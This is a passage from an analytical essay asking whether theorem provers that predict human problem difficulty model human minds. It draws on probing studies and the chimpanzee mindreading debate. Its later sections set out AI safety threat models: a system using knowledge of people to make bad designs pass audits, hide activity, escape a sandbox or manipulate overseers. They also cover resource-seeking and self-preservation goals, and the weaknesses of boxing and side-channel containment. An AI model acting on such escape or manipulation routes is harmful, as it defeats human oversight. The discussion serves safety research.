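A rough calculation puts the probe and the word counts on a common scale. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then knowing one of them provides

I = −½ × log₂(1 − r²)

bits of information about the other. One bit is enough to halve the typical error of a prediction. Treating the rank correlations as ordinary correlations gives:

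- for a probe at 0.85, −½ × log₂(0.2775), or about 0.92 bits per problem
- for word frequencies at 0.72, −½ × log₂(0.4816), or about 0.53 bits
- for length at 0.15, about 0.02 bits.

By this estimate, word counts alone provide more than half as much information about human difficulty as the activations do. The estimate treats rank correlations approximately. The exact conversion for normal variables would add about 0.05 bits or less to each figure, but difficulty scores between 0 and 1 aren't really normal.

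The difference of about 0.4 bits doesn't strictly measure what the activations add to the words, because the information in the two overlaps to an unknown extent. Measuring that would require a predictor that uses both. A better formula based on the text might also outperform word frequencies and shrink the difference.

Whatever the activations add could come from several sources. The model may represent the mathematics more fully than a word count does, including how many steps a solution needs, or it may remember the problem. AMC problems and their solutions have been online for years, often with the problem's number, which indicates difficulty because contest organisers tend to put the hardest problems last. A model that has read forum posts in which students call a problem hard also doesn't need to infer its difficulty. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) checked a large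 pool of open training data for copies and paraphrases of test problems, and found matches for 90% of one set of AMC problems from 2023.

### Attention heads and other languages

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the difficulty signal in attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. They fitted a linear probe to the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much each head raised or lowered the probe's prediction. Four heads responded mainly to easy problems and four others to hard ones. Doubling the output of the "hard" heads and cutting that of the "easy" heads to a tenth raised the predicted difficulty of level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8.

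That demonstration is partly circular, because the probe that chose the heads also measured the effect. Lee and colleagues checked it with a second probe, fitted on separate data. When they tried to make Qwen represent hard problems as easier, changing the chosen heads lowered the second probe's prediction by 0.135, but changing randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. In two other models, the chosen heads lowered the prediction by 0.653 and 0.273, and random heads barely changed it. Results were also mixed when they tried to make easy problems register as harder. Some models may therefore have specialised heads, but the evidence for them in Qwen, the paper's main example, is weak.

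The labels are a bigger problem here. According to He and colleagues, who built the dataset, GPT-4o assigned the difficulty levels by rating each problem six times against a contest community's guidelines, although Lee and colleagues describe the dataset as annotated by humans. The probes therefore predict GPT-4o's ratings from another language model's activations, with no data on which problems people failed.

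Lee and colleagues also tested how much of the probes' correlation with the labels other quantities could explain. Qwen's probe had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the labels, but only 0.10 remained after they controlled for the prompt's length and topic and the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. For the other two models, 0.43 and 0.29 remained. When they applied the probes to a different set of problems, with difficulty levels from another source, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.47. A probe that measured a general property of problems should have correlated more strongly with the new difficulty levels.

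For *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues translated the AMC problems into 21 languages. A probe fitted to a model's early layers in one language could rank problems by difficulty fairly well in another. Probes on later layers were more accurate within a language but transferred less well. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the models first form an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on the language and then refine it.

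This rules out the simplest version of the word-frequency explanation, since a table of English words is useless for a problem in another language. A version based on topic remains possible, because a translated problem about polynomials is still about polynomials, and a multilingual model represents that topic in much the same way in both languages.

The translated problems also kept their original labels, which describe students who sat the contests in English. Nobody measured how students who speak the other languages would do. Translation should change how hard some problems are. For example, the spinner question that confused English learners would presumably lose its ambiguous "one" in many languages. A model with detailed information about students would predict that change, but a probe that transfers perfectly would not reflect it. The transfer result is therefore evidence for a signal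 about the problems and, if anything, slight evidence against one about particular readers.

### Whether the models can imitate a weaker student

If a language model could use its difficulty signal as part of a representation of students, it should be able to answer a test as a weak student would, getting easy questions right and hard ones wrong in roughly the same proportions. Education researchers have tried having models do this because it would save the cost of testing new questions on real students.

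The results are mixed. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, a paper from October 2026, reviews experiments in which researchers told models to act as examinees of low, average or high proficiency.

According to this 2026 review, the models' scores didn't reliably follow the instructions, and the most capable models were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes similar findings from earlier work, in which strong models beat average students unless researchers guided them, and weaker models matched students only incidentally.

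By contrast, *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports considerable success. The study had open models play classrooms of American pupils with different levels of proficiency, then fitted item response models to the simulated answers to estimate how difficult each question was. These estimates correlated with real results from a national test at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. The correlations are high, even allowing for the fact that they come from the best of several set-ups.

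It's less clear what produced them. Models that were worse at mathematics gave better predictions than stronger ones. Perhaps the simulated pupils fail mostly on problems the model itself finds hard, and a weak model's difficulties are closer to a child's. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* describes another method that uses the models' own difficulties directly. Instead of asking a model to play pupils, it uses a group of stronger and weaker language models as the class, although it needs real students' answers to match the models to levels of ability. But in *Take Out Your Calculators*, giving the simulated pupils names also improved the predictions, and so did balancing the names by gender and race. The names may only have made the answers more varied, or the models may have drawn on associations between kinds of pupil and kinds of mistake, which would be information about people,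 however crude.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, may help. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer at different levels of ability, to recover the whole curve that links students' ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. The correlations were encouraging for the larger models, but the authors don't yet consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes tests.

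So a language model can contain a good ranking of problems by human difficulty without being able to behave like the humans who attempt them. This is some evidence that a language model can encode difficulty without having a usable model of students. It isn't conclusive, because imitation takes more than knowledge. A chess teacher may know exactly what beginners overlook and still find it hard to play like them. Few of these studies examined the internals of the models they tested, so it's also hard to say that any particular one had the ranking but lacked a usable model of students.

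### What provers have been tested for

Research on difficulty in formal provers has aimed to help the prover search. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps remain in a Lean proof. They ran an existing prover on theorems from Mathlib and another Lean collection, kept the shortest proof it found for each theorem, and labelled every intermediate state with the number of steps left. Most of the proofs were very short (2.5 steps on average), so they removed many of the short ones to give longer proofs more weight.

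Then they fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. Its predictions were off by 5.1 steps on average when it was given only the current state of the proof, and by 3.2 steps when it was also given the tactics used so far. Using the predictions to guide the search improved the success rate on Mathlib theorems by 3.8% from a baseline of 41.4%.

The number of remaining steps measures how hard a problem is for the machine, since it depends on which proofs the prover found and which tactics it had. George and colleagues didn't compare their predictions with anything people did. They also trained a separate model to make the predictions, so their results don't directly show what the prover's own activations contain.

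*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) uses a different measure of machine difficulty. A prover may succeed on one version of a theorem and fail on an equivalent one, so the method generates several rewritings and picks the most promising. It ranks them by "theorem surprise", which it computes from the text of the statement as a low-compute substitute for the prover's chance of success. Much of what this score captures is presumably specific to the machine (the m_i of the earlier split), because the rewritings all express the same mathematics.

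No published study appears to have fitted a probe for human difficulty to a Lean prover's activations, so Premise 1 is untested in the systems the argument is about.

The results from language models don't show whether provers represent how hard humans find a problem, because every model in these studies learned from text that people wrote. Results from the half-billion-parameter model suggest that much of the difficulty signal comes from that text rather than from solving problems.

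Testing today's provers wouldn't fully settle the question either. Most open Lean provers began as language models, so a successful probe could be detecting what they learned before they were trained on Lean. Minimo started from only axioms, but it's far too weak for contest problems. The difficulty labels also don't match the Lean task, because a contest asks students to find an answer, while the Lean version usually states the answer and asks for a proof, which can be much easier or much harder.

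Still, a strong prover very likely contains some signal that correlates with human difficulty. Training rewards it for estimating how much work a proof will take, and some of that work is the same for humans and provers. GPT-OSS's success probe gives a very rough idea of how strong the signal might be. Nobody fitted that probe to human results, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.65 with them, or about 0.2 to 0.4 bits per problem by the earlier formula. GPT-OSS learned from human text, so the correlation might be lower in a prover that didn't. If a researcher found a correlation of 0.6 in a prover trained only on formal mathematics, premise 1 would be true as stated, but machine difficulty (how hard the problems are for the prover itself) could explain the whole correlation.

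## When encoding a regularity amounts to modelling the minds behind it

Premise 3 of the argument is that to encode and use a fact about minds is to model minds. Encoding alone isn't enough. In a dry climate, a tree grows a thin ring in a dry year and a thick one in a wet year, so its rings encode past rainfall. But the tree contains no model of the weather, because you couldn't use its rings to work out how much rain would have fallen if the wind had come from another direction.

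*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations from information on the grounds that only representations can be false. In the usage it describes, information is whatever one can learn from an object's causal history, so it is always true. If beetles stunt a tree in a wet year, somebody might misread the thin ring as a sign of low rainfall, but the ring is a trace of the beetles and makes no false claim about rain.

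A tree does not use its record of the rain, but a prover could well use a difficulty signal to decide where to search. A signal that the system uses is therefore the harder case for premise 3.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents some property of a network's inputs. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. (Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and not as a strict definition.)

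A successful probe shows only that the activations meet the information criterion. To test whether the system uses the information, Harding would remove some of it from the activations, change nothing else, and see whether the system performs its task worse. This is difficult in practice. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so the change has to reduce what any plausible probe could extract. It may also damage information about other properties that the same activations carry.

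A test for human difficulty could be seriously misleading if it also removed other information a prover needs. Suppose a prover relies on an estimate of its own search cost, and this estimate has a correlation of 0.6 with students' failure rates. If researchers remove everything in the activations that predicts student failure, they also remove much of the estimate of search cost. The prover then finds fewer proofs, which could be mistaken for evidence that it had been using human difficulty. A fair test would remove only h_i and g_i(G), the parts of difficulty that come from how people think and what they have learned, and leave s_i, the part that any solver would share. If the prover then works as well as before, it doesn't use human difficulty as such.

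Harding illustrates error with BERT, an early language model from Google. If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one explanation is that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Harding ties this kind of error to the task, since an incorrect representation leads the rest of the system to treat the input as something it isn't, which usually makes the output worse.

Euler's four-square identity is laborious for students but easy in Lean. Suppose the prover's signal ranks it among the easiest problems. That ranking is badly wrong as an estimate of how students will do, but it's right about how much search the proof needs, so it saves the prover effort. A signal that agreed with the students would make the prover work worse. By Harding's criteria, then, this signal represents how much search a proof needs, and a researcher who reads it as human difficulty is making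 the same mistake as someone who reads beetle damage as drought.

Not every philosopher accepts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the one about error and objects to making representation relative to a task. Accepting that objection would remove the neatest way of choosing between two correlated quantities. But the paper still requires the information to play a role in the system's behaviour, so it would matter whether removing h_i and g_i(G) changed that behaviour.

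### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question about chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that correctly predicts what another will do might have some notion of what the other sees and knows, or it might just know a lot about how chimpanzees behave.

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what comes next. They doubt that any experiment had shown more. They criticise, among others, a well-known study by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food that an experimenter placed in one of two cups. The subordinate, which got a head start, often went for the food when it alone had watched the experimenter place it, but was less likely to do so when the dominant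 had watched too.

A rule about behaviour would explain what the subordinate does just as well as an understanding that seeing leads to knowing. The rule is that a dominant that was present and facing the food will probably go after it. In a further test, one dominant watched the food go in and a different one then came to the door. Povinelli and Vonk point out that the rule also explains this case, since the newcomer wasn't there when the food went in.

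This is the "logical problem". Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets it out with arrows. Let s be an observable situation, m the other animal's mental state and b its behaviour. A mind reader reasons

s → m → b,

and a behaviour reader reasons s → b. Any animal that knows the longer chain also has everything it needs for the shorter one. So whenever mind reading would explain a success, behaviour reading would explain it too.

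Derek Penn and Povinelli argued for behaviour rules in several papers from 2007 onwards. They don't deny that chimpanzees act as if they understood seeing. As Halina reports their position, their opponents must show that a variable for mental states lets the animal do something it couldn't have done without one. They also don't think the rules are simple reflexes. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (Buckner 2014) quotes passages in which they credit animals with learning that goes beyond statistics and captures causal structure. This makes their position hard to refute, because behaviour rules can be as complex as they need to be to explain the results.

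### Replies, and experiments to break the tie

Halina's reply is that the logical problem proves too much. Mind readers aren't telepathic, so they always infer mental states from something observable, and one can always cut out the middle step and describe the result as a rule about observable things. The same trick would work on any scientific theory that mentions unobservable causes. No single experiment can defeat it, but a varied set can count against it. Chimpanzees treat an agent as unable to see when its eyes are closed, when it faces away and when an opaque barrier is in the way. If these situations have nothing observable in common, the best explanation is that the animal groups them by what they do have in common, which is that the agent can't see. (Sceptics answer that they do share something observable, namely the lack of a clear line of gaze.)

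Andrew Whiten's idea of an "intervening variable" helps explain why such a grouping would be useful. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, consider it the closest thing to a proposal that could settle the dispute. Suppose there are six signs that a rival can't see and five decisions that depend on it, such as whether to take food or hide it. Linking each sign directly to each decision would require 6 × 5 = 30 links. With a variable for "can't see" between them, 6 + 5 = 11 are enough, and a newly learned sign immediately affects all five decisions. However, simplicity can favour either side. *Snipping or Editing?* describes Elliott Sober's version of the comparison, in which behaviour reading is simpler because it has one fewer intervening variable. Behaviour reading is simpler with one sign and one decision, but not with many of each.

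Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment to test whether chimpanzees reason about what others see or only about how they behave. A chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, a red one that blocks its view and a blue one that it can see through. It then chooses which of two people to beg for food from, one wearing the red bucket and the other the blue. It has never seen how anyone behaves in the buckets, so if it begs from the person in the blue one, it is apparently using its own experience to work out what that person can see.

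Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a version of this with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first learned at close range that a cloth barrier was either opaque or see-through, though the two kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. The costumed figure moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The study tested where the apes expected the man to search when he came back and reached between the boxes.

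The researchers measured how long each ape looked at either box. Only 30 of the 47 looked at a box during the reach. Among those, apes that knew the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object (p = 0.019), while the others showed no preference. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). But there was no difference in which box the apes looked at first (p = 0.46), so the evidence is fairly modest. Other results are mixed. Chimpanzees had failed earlier versions that involved begging or following someone's gaze, but passed one in which they competed for food. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports a negative result.

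Even a clear success wouldn't have ended the argument because, as Kano and colleagues concede, an ape might learn only that the barrier blocks lines of sight, and then apply a rule about how agents behave when something blocks theirs. Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, had already argued that Povinelli and Vonk's test was open to their own objection, and suggested testing whether apes look for explanations of odd behaviour instead of whether they can predict it. Povinelli later became more pessimistic and wrote that comparative psychologists' approaches were doomed to fail.

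A more elaborate experiment proposed by Robert Lurz has the same problem. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. Separately, it learns from toys that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. If it then goes for a yellow banana behind the red screen, it seems to expect the dominant chimpanzee to see the banana as orange. Buckner points out that the subordinate might only have learned to treat "yellow thing behind a red screen" and "orange thing in the open" as having the same consequences.

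Buckner concludes that the two sides disagree about what it takes to represent something, and that better experiments alone can't resolve this. People recognise cows by their look, sound and smell, so a well enough disguised horse would fool them. A sceptic could say that nobody has a concept of cows, only of how cows look, sound and smell. Buckner adapts a reply from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which is to look at how the representation changes with learning. If people fooled by the horse learn new signs that pick out real cows better, their concept is about cows. By the same test, an animal represents seeing if it can learn new signs of seeing, drop misleading ones, and so get closer to tracking what others really see.

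### What carries over to a prover

The logical problem applies here almost unchanged. Whenever a prover's signal matches what students fail, something in the students' minds could explain the match, but so could features of the problems alone. One more correlation with student results won't show which explanation is right. Halina's reply also applies: the mental explanation would gain support if the signal followed student failures across many situations that share only the students' state of mind.

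Buckner's test gives a clearer answer for provers than for apes. When a chimpanzee mispredicts a rival, it loses food and can learn from its error about the other animal. When a prover misjudges a problem's difficulty, training moves its estimate towards the work the proof took. Developers first fitted AlphaProof's value output to human-written proofs, and training then moved it towards the system's own proofs. Where the work a prover needs doesn't match how often students fail, this kind of training makes the estimate a poorer guide to student failure.

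Chimpanzees also grow up among other chimpanzees, and both sides of the dispute agree that they represent the behaviour of others. A prover trained only on formal mathematics might represent nobody's behaviour at all, so a deflationary reading is possible for it but not for the chimpanzee. Unlike a prover, chimpanzees share ancestors with us, which gives some reason to expect their minds to resemble ours.

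Researchers can also read all of a network's activations, alter them, and train a second copy on different data, none of which they can do with an ape. This makes it much easier to find out which variables the network contains and what each one affects. Researchers still have to decide what counts as modelling a mind, and to do that it helps to specify which changes in the world a signal can track.

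### Three grades

Write x for a problem and k for everything that one person knows, believes and can do.

A **task statistic** is a function F(x) of the problem alone, with no term that varies between populations. It estimates how much work a new problem would take for any solver with comparable tools. Someone can add a number for a group's ability, which makes every problem easier or harder together, but that number comes from outside F(x).

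A **population regularity** is a function F_G(x) fitted to a group of people, G. Its predictions extend to new problems and include mistakes that only people make. If the group changes, its predictions stay the same until someone supplies the new group's results.

A **model of human minds** is a function F(x, k) that gives the probability that a person with knowledge k fails problem x. A group's failure rate is the average of F(x, k) over its members, so the model can predict the failure rate of an untested group from a description of what its members know. If one person learns something, k changes, and so do the predictions for that person.

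| | New problem | New population | New belief or skill in one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statistic | follows | doesn't follow | doesn't follow |
| Population regularity | follows | follows only with new results | doesn't follow |
| Model of human minds | follows | follows from a description | follows |

As in the earlier example, some pupils think that 0.35 is larger than 0.4. By a task statistic, the comparison would be trivial. A population regularity could record that a surprising number of ten-year-olds get it wrong. A model of human minds would have a variable for the misconception. It would also predict that the same pupils put 0.125 above 0.3, that they correctly put 0.45 above 0.3 but for a bad reason, and that all of this changes once a teacher explains place value.

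Premise 3 is true of a model of human minds more or less by definition, and false of a task statistic, even one the prover uses constantly. A population regularity is harder to classify. It contains something specific to people, and a system could use it, but it has no variables for what anyone thinks. It resembles a behaviour rule in the chimpanzee dispute. Calling it a "model of minds" would stretch the phrase a long way, though the regularity might still matter for safety.

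There are no sharp boundaries between these grades, and Buckner doesn't see a need for one in the animal case either. A population regularity fitted to thousands of narrowly defined groups ("fourth graders in their first year of learning English") begins to behave like a model. A model can also be as crude as a single variable for whether someone has studied algebra. Chess networks that imitate players of a chosen rating seem to fall somewhere in between.

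### Two provers with the same probe score

Suppose researchers fit probes for human difficulty to two formal provers and get the same score from both. In the first prover, the probe reads an estimate of how much search a problem needs, which happens to match how often students fail. The second prover uses variables for what students have learned at school and how much they can hold in memory to predict how often they fail.

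Suppose two problems, P and Q, need the same amount of search, and 80% of students fail each one. Both provers therefore predict an 80% failure rate for each problem. A teacher then shows the students a new method that does several of the steps in P at once but doesn't help with Q. Afterwards, 90% of the students know the method, and they fail P only 30% of the time.

The student prover, once its schooling variable reflects the lesson, predicts a failure rate on P of

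0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35,

and leaves Q at 80%. It might even raise Q slightly, if it has a variable for students who try a new method on everything. The cost prover still gives 80% for both. Nothing about P has changed, and neither has the prover.

A researcher could retest the students and refit the cost prover's probe, but then the information that the lesson worked would come from the researcher's data. The researcher could also add the method to the cost prover's library, which would shorten its search and lower its estimate for P. This would improve the prediction for the students, but only because they happened to be taught the same method. If the prover were given the method and the students never had the lesson, the prediction would get worse.

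The cost prover has only its own abilities to work with and doesn't represent anyone else. The apes in the barrier experiment also had only their own experience of the cloth, but they apparently applied it to someone else.

One lesson wouldn't prove that the student prover has a model, for the reason Povinelli and Vonk gave. It might have stored only a rule that problems like P become easier after lessons like this one. That rule would help little if the students then got calculators, half the time, or a different lesson. A prover with a variable for memory should predict that calculators help with every long calculation, including kinds nobody has tested the students on. Experiments to separate the grades would need to vary the students' conditions and the kinds of problem in this way.

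It is also unclear why training would give the student prover a schooling variable that its input never changes. The input is a Lean statement, which has no place to record that a class has had a lesson, so someone would have to find the variable among the activations and change it by hand.

### Does good prediction force a model?

One answer is that a network can hardly predict human failures well enough without modelling the skills behind them. Suppose a network has to predict how 200 groups of students do on 1,000 problems. A table of the failure rates has 200,000 entries. If failure mostly depends on 20 skills, the network could instead store which skills each problem needs (1,000 × 20 numbers) and how common each skill is in each group (200 × 20 numbers), for a total of 24,000 numbers, about an eighth of the table. Each new group would add 20 numbers instead of 1,000. A network with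 limited capacity would therefore do better by finding the skills, even though nobody labelled them or asked for them.

If this is right, the grades are only stages that a network passes through as it gets better at predicting people. A ranking with a correlation of 0.6 might contain only s_i, but to reach 0.95 a network would have to predict exactly where people differ from other solvers, and those differences come from what people know and how they think. The task statistic that looks safe would then be an undertrained model of minds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) surveys, among other debates, whether language models build "world models" of this general kind.

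The argument seems sound for a system that predicts many different people, but it depends on that variety. With one group, the table has 1,000 entries, while the version with skills needs 20,020 numbers, so storing the skills is wasteful. The two are the same size at a little over 20 groups. These figures are only illustrative, and a real network wouldn't store a literal table because it has to handle new problems too, but it still gains nothing from representing a variable that stays constant throughout its training.

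A prover trained purely on formal mathematics doesn't even have one group to predict. Its reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof, and

P(accepted | statement, proof, facts about people) = P(accepted | statement, proof).

Both sides are 0 or 1 (leaving aside time limits), and nothing about students can change which value they take. A variable for schooling would use up capacity without improving the verdict on any proof. One could in principle appear by accident, but a set of variables that work together to predict how students reason would be very unlikely to. The best reply to the claim that prediction forces modelling is that the pressure to model minds comes from having human behaviour to predict, and this task has no human behaviour to predict.

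How far the reply applies to a real prover depends on how the prover was trained. Text written by people contains students' mistakes and teachers' corrections, so a network that learns to predict it is under the full pressure to model the minds behind it. When AlphaProof trained on Mathlib proofs, it learned to predict the tactics people had chosen. Those choices are human behaviour too, although they are better evidence of Lean users' habits than of their beliefs.

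Reinforcement learning on contest problems is an intermediate case. People don't influence whether Lean accepts a proof, but they chose the problems to suit strong students. A prover could exploit this by trying short, elementary proofs first. This requires only a fixed habit, which reflects a population regularity about the people who set contests. Minimo generates its own conjectures from axioms, so it has almost no such regularity to exploit.

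The reply has a weak point, however, because a prover has good reason to model one solver, itself. If it can add lemmas to its library, it benefits from estimating how much easier a given lemma would make a problem. For that it needs a function C(x, L), where L is the list of available tools and so represents what a solver can do. If someone gave this prover a list of the methods that students know, it would predict that the lesson makes P easier and doesn't change the difficulty of Q, which is most of what the student prover did.

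It would still miss the slips in long calculations, the pupils who think 0.35 is larger than 0.4, and the students who try the new method on Q. It would also have to be given information about what students have learned. So C(x, L) isn't a model of human minds by the definition above, but it is much closer to one than a single stored value. A prover could learn it without any data about people.

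## What makes knowledge of people dangerous, and what a difficulty signal lacks

Premise 4 of the argument is that any model of human minds is safety-relevant. The usual reasons for worrying about such models concern what a system can do to people, and some systems can do a fair amount to people without modelling their minds. Those reasons could therefore apply even to a prover with only a task statistic, which contains no model of human minds.

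### The case against human models

The main worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* is about audits. Suppose developers want an AI to design a city's transit system. They first test it on invented cities, and its designs seem sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the system has learned a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because a bad design is unlikely to look good by accident. If the system has also learned what people find convincing, the design might look good because of that knowledge instead.

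Suppose 80% of the designs are good, and the audit passes 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 97%, of the designs that pass are good. If the system learns to make bad designs as convincing as good ones, 90% of the bad ones pass too. The figure then falls to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80%, which is what the developers would have believed without any audit.

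Keeping knowledge of people out of the system doesn't fully remove the problem. Developers who notice a flaw will fix the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the one inside training, where selection happens far more often.

Most of the audit of a formal prover doesn't involve human judgement, because Lean checks the proofs. The argument therefore applies only to the parts that people still judge, mainly whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

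Kumar and Garrabrant's second concern is that bugs do more harm in a system that contains information about people. In their toy example, a sign error in the objective would make a system built to satisfy human preferences work against them, while a system built to solve puzzles would presumably just become bad at puzzles. (They add that a system that encodes human values accurately also gives outsiders something to threaten.) A difficulty signal with the wrong sign would rank problems backwards and waste the prover's time.

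They also worry that a bug could leave a system pursuing a goal its developers never wanted. A good psychological model would make it easier for such a system to hide its activity, break out of a secure computer or manipulate its overseers, because it would help the system work out what mistakes people might make and how they might respond. They describe modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space". Their remaining arguments, about mistreating simulated minds and accidentally creating agents inside the system, depend on the system running something like a person, and a ranking of mathematics problems is far from that.

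### What "close to manipulation" means

Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to these claims in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, with a clearer idea of what he meant by "close". He thought a system that models people might slide into manipulating them, but his main point was about oversight. He suggested that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he had no hope that they could tell legitimate modelling of a system's overseers from modelling intended to manipulate them. So he wanted to treat any modelling of people as a sign of trouble.

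Shah preferred to think of modelling people as a scale from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no property. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task. Physics needs very little information about people, while sales and marketing need a lot.

Shah also thought that avoiding this information would mean giving up too much. Human oversight of how a system reasons, and not just of its answers, could make it much safer, but feedback on its reasoning will also teach it something about the people giving the feedback. During the conversation, Shah came to accept that it could learn a lot about them this way. He guessed that for a physics system, feedback on reasoning might carry ten times as much information about humans as feedback on results alone (he said he had made the number up), while for a sales system it would add almost nothing. He still thought that overseeing the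 reasoning was far more likely to work than not overseeing it.

Shah also objected that a much more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them quickly, whatever its developers had left out of the training data. Garrabrant didn't claim that his approach was safer overall. He thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk, and he wanted people to work on both because neither satisfied him.

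Formal mathematics narrows this disagreement a little. Lean gives Kim and Yun's provers credit for individual tactics, so they receive feedback on their reasoning without a human judge. But Lean can check only whether a step is valid. It can't detect whether a system has started to pursue something other than proofs, which Shah would want an overseer to look for.

A strong prover very likely contains some signal that correlates with students' results, so overseers who followed Garrabrant's early line and stopped training whenever a probe found information about people would stop every competent prover. If they made an exception for difficulty, they would need a way to tell harmless information about people from the harmful kind, and the early line was meant to make that unnecessary. A difficulty signal could therefore make oversight harder even if nothing could ever use it to manipulate anyone.

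A better measure of "information about people" might help. Garrabrant suggested something like mutual information. For a signal S and people's failures F, this is

I(S; F) = H(F) − H(F | S),

where H(F) is the uncertainty about F, and H(F | S) is the average uncertainty left after reading S. By the earlier rough estimate, a prover's difficulty signal might score a few tenths of a bit per problem. But I(S; F) can be positive when neither quantity has influenced the other, since both depend on the problem. Someone in the audience, Donald Hobson, objected that mutual information was too low a bar, and proposed counting only what remains after allowing for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant it as the actual test, and that the right concept, perhaps a "logical" mutual information, might not exist yet.

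For a prover, the obvious background fact to hold fixed is mathematics itself. We can then ask whether the trained network would have been different if people had been different. The mutual information I(network; people), calculated over the ways people might have been, measures this dependence. It would be zero for a prover trained on inputs that don't depend on people, even if the prover's estimate of how much search a proof needs predicted students' failures rather well. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real network, but it can still guide the choice of training data.

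### Hubinger on "STEM AI"

The plan closest to a full proposal for a domain-restricted design is "STEM AI", which Hubinger (2020) compared with other plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it wasn't representing anything else. This should make the model much less able to deceive people.

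Hubinger doubts that the training objective is safe in itself. In the limit, the systems that do best at such problems would probably have goals such as gaining resources and staying in operation, which would put them in conflict with people. The hope is that the transparency tools and the lack of human models would together stop such a system from emerging. Even then, a system that reasoned only about its assigned problems might build another system that reasoned about other things too.

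STEM AI is also the only one of the 11 plans that couldn't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning an AI means aligning it with people. It might cure diseases or design new materials, but it could also produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without making that AI safer. None of these objections depends on whether the system can rank problems by human difficulty, so they would still apply if that ability were harmless.

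### Three standards, and the octopus test

A developer who promises to keep people out of a system could be promising any of these:

- **No information about people.** Nothing in the system would help anyone predict a fact about people.
- **No model of human minds.** The system has no variables for what people know, believe or can do.
- **No usable capacity to predict or steer people.** Whatever the system contains, it can't use it to affect people in a way that matters.

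*Side-channels*, a post by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), makes the most careful attempt to meet the "no information" standard. It argues that developers can prevent a specialised AI from learning particular facts about, say, human psychology or virology if they meet two conditions. They must train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where atoms behaved differently and octopus-like beings made of organosilicon had built the AI. They must also run it in a sandbox with no clock, network or source of randomness.

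The reasoning behind the octopus condition is Bayesian. When a system compares the hypotheses "humans made this" and "octopuses made this",

new odds = old odds × P(inputs | humans) / P(inputs | octopuses).

If the inputs are equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however clever the system is. Dalrymple's model case in *Side-channels* is a system that learns Go by playing against itself. A simulator of solid objects with random shapes would be more useful but slightly riskier.

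The sandbox matters because a deterministic calculation can depend only on its inputs. Some readers objected that real computers aren't perfect calculators, since the way a machine rounds numbers gives hints about its hardware, and a fault in a memory chip is an event from the outside world. Dalrymple replied by citing error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so the whole run would be expected to have between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults, and those would be random. The critics were right that a single exploitable bug could undo the guarantee. Still, a rounding convention contains very little about how people think, so information about human psychology seems much more likely to enter through the inputs.

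In the comments on *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a later post that adopts both conditions, one commenter argued that even the format and range of abstract technical problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology, so information about people wouldn't stay at zero. Another pointed out that little useful work would satisfy the octopus condition. To design a faster processor, for example, a system would need to know how existing factories work, which tools people can buy and what they want a processor to do.

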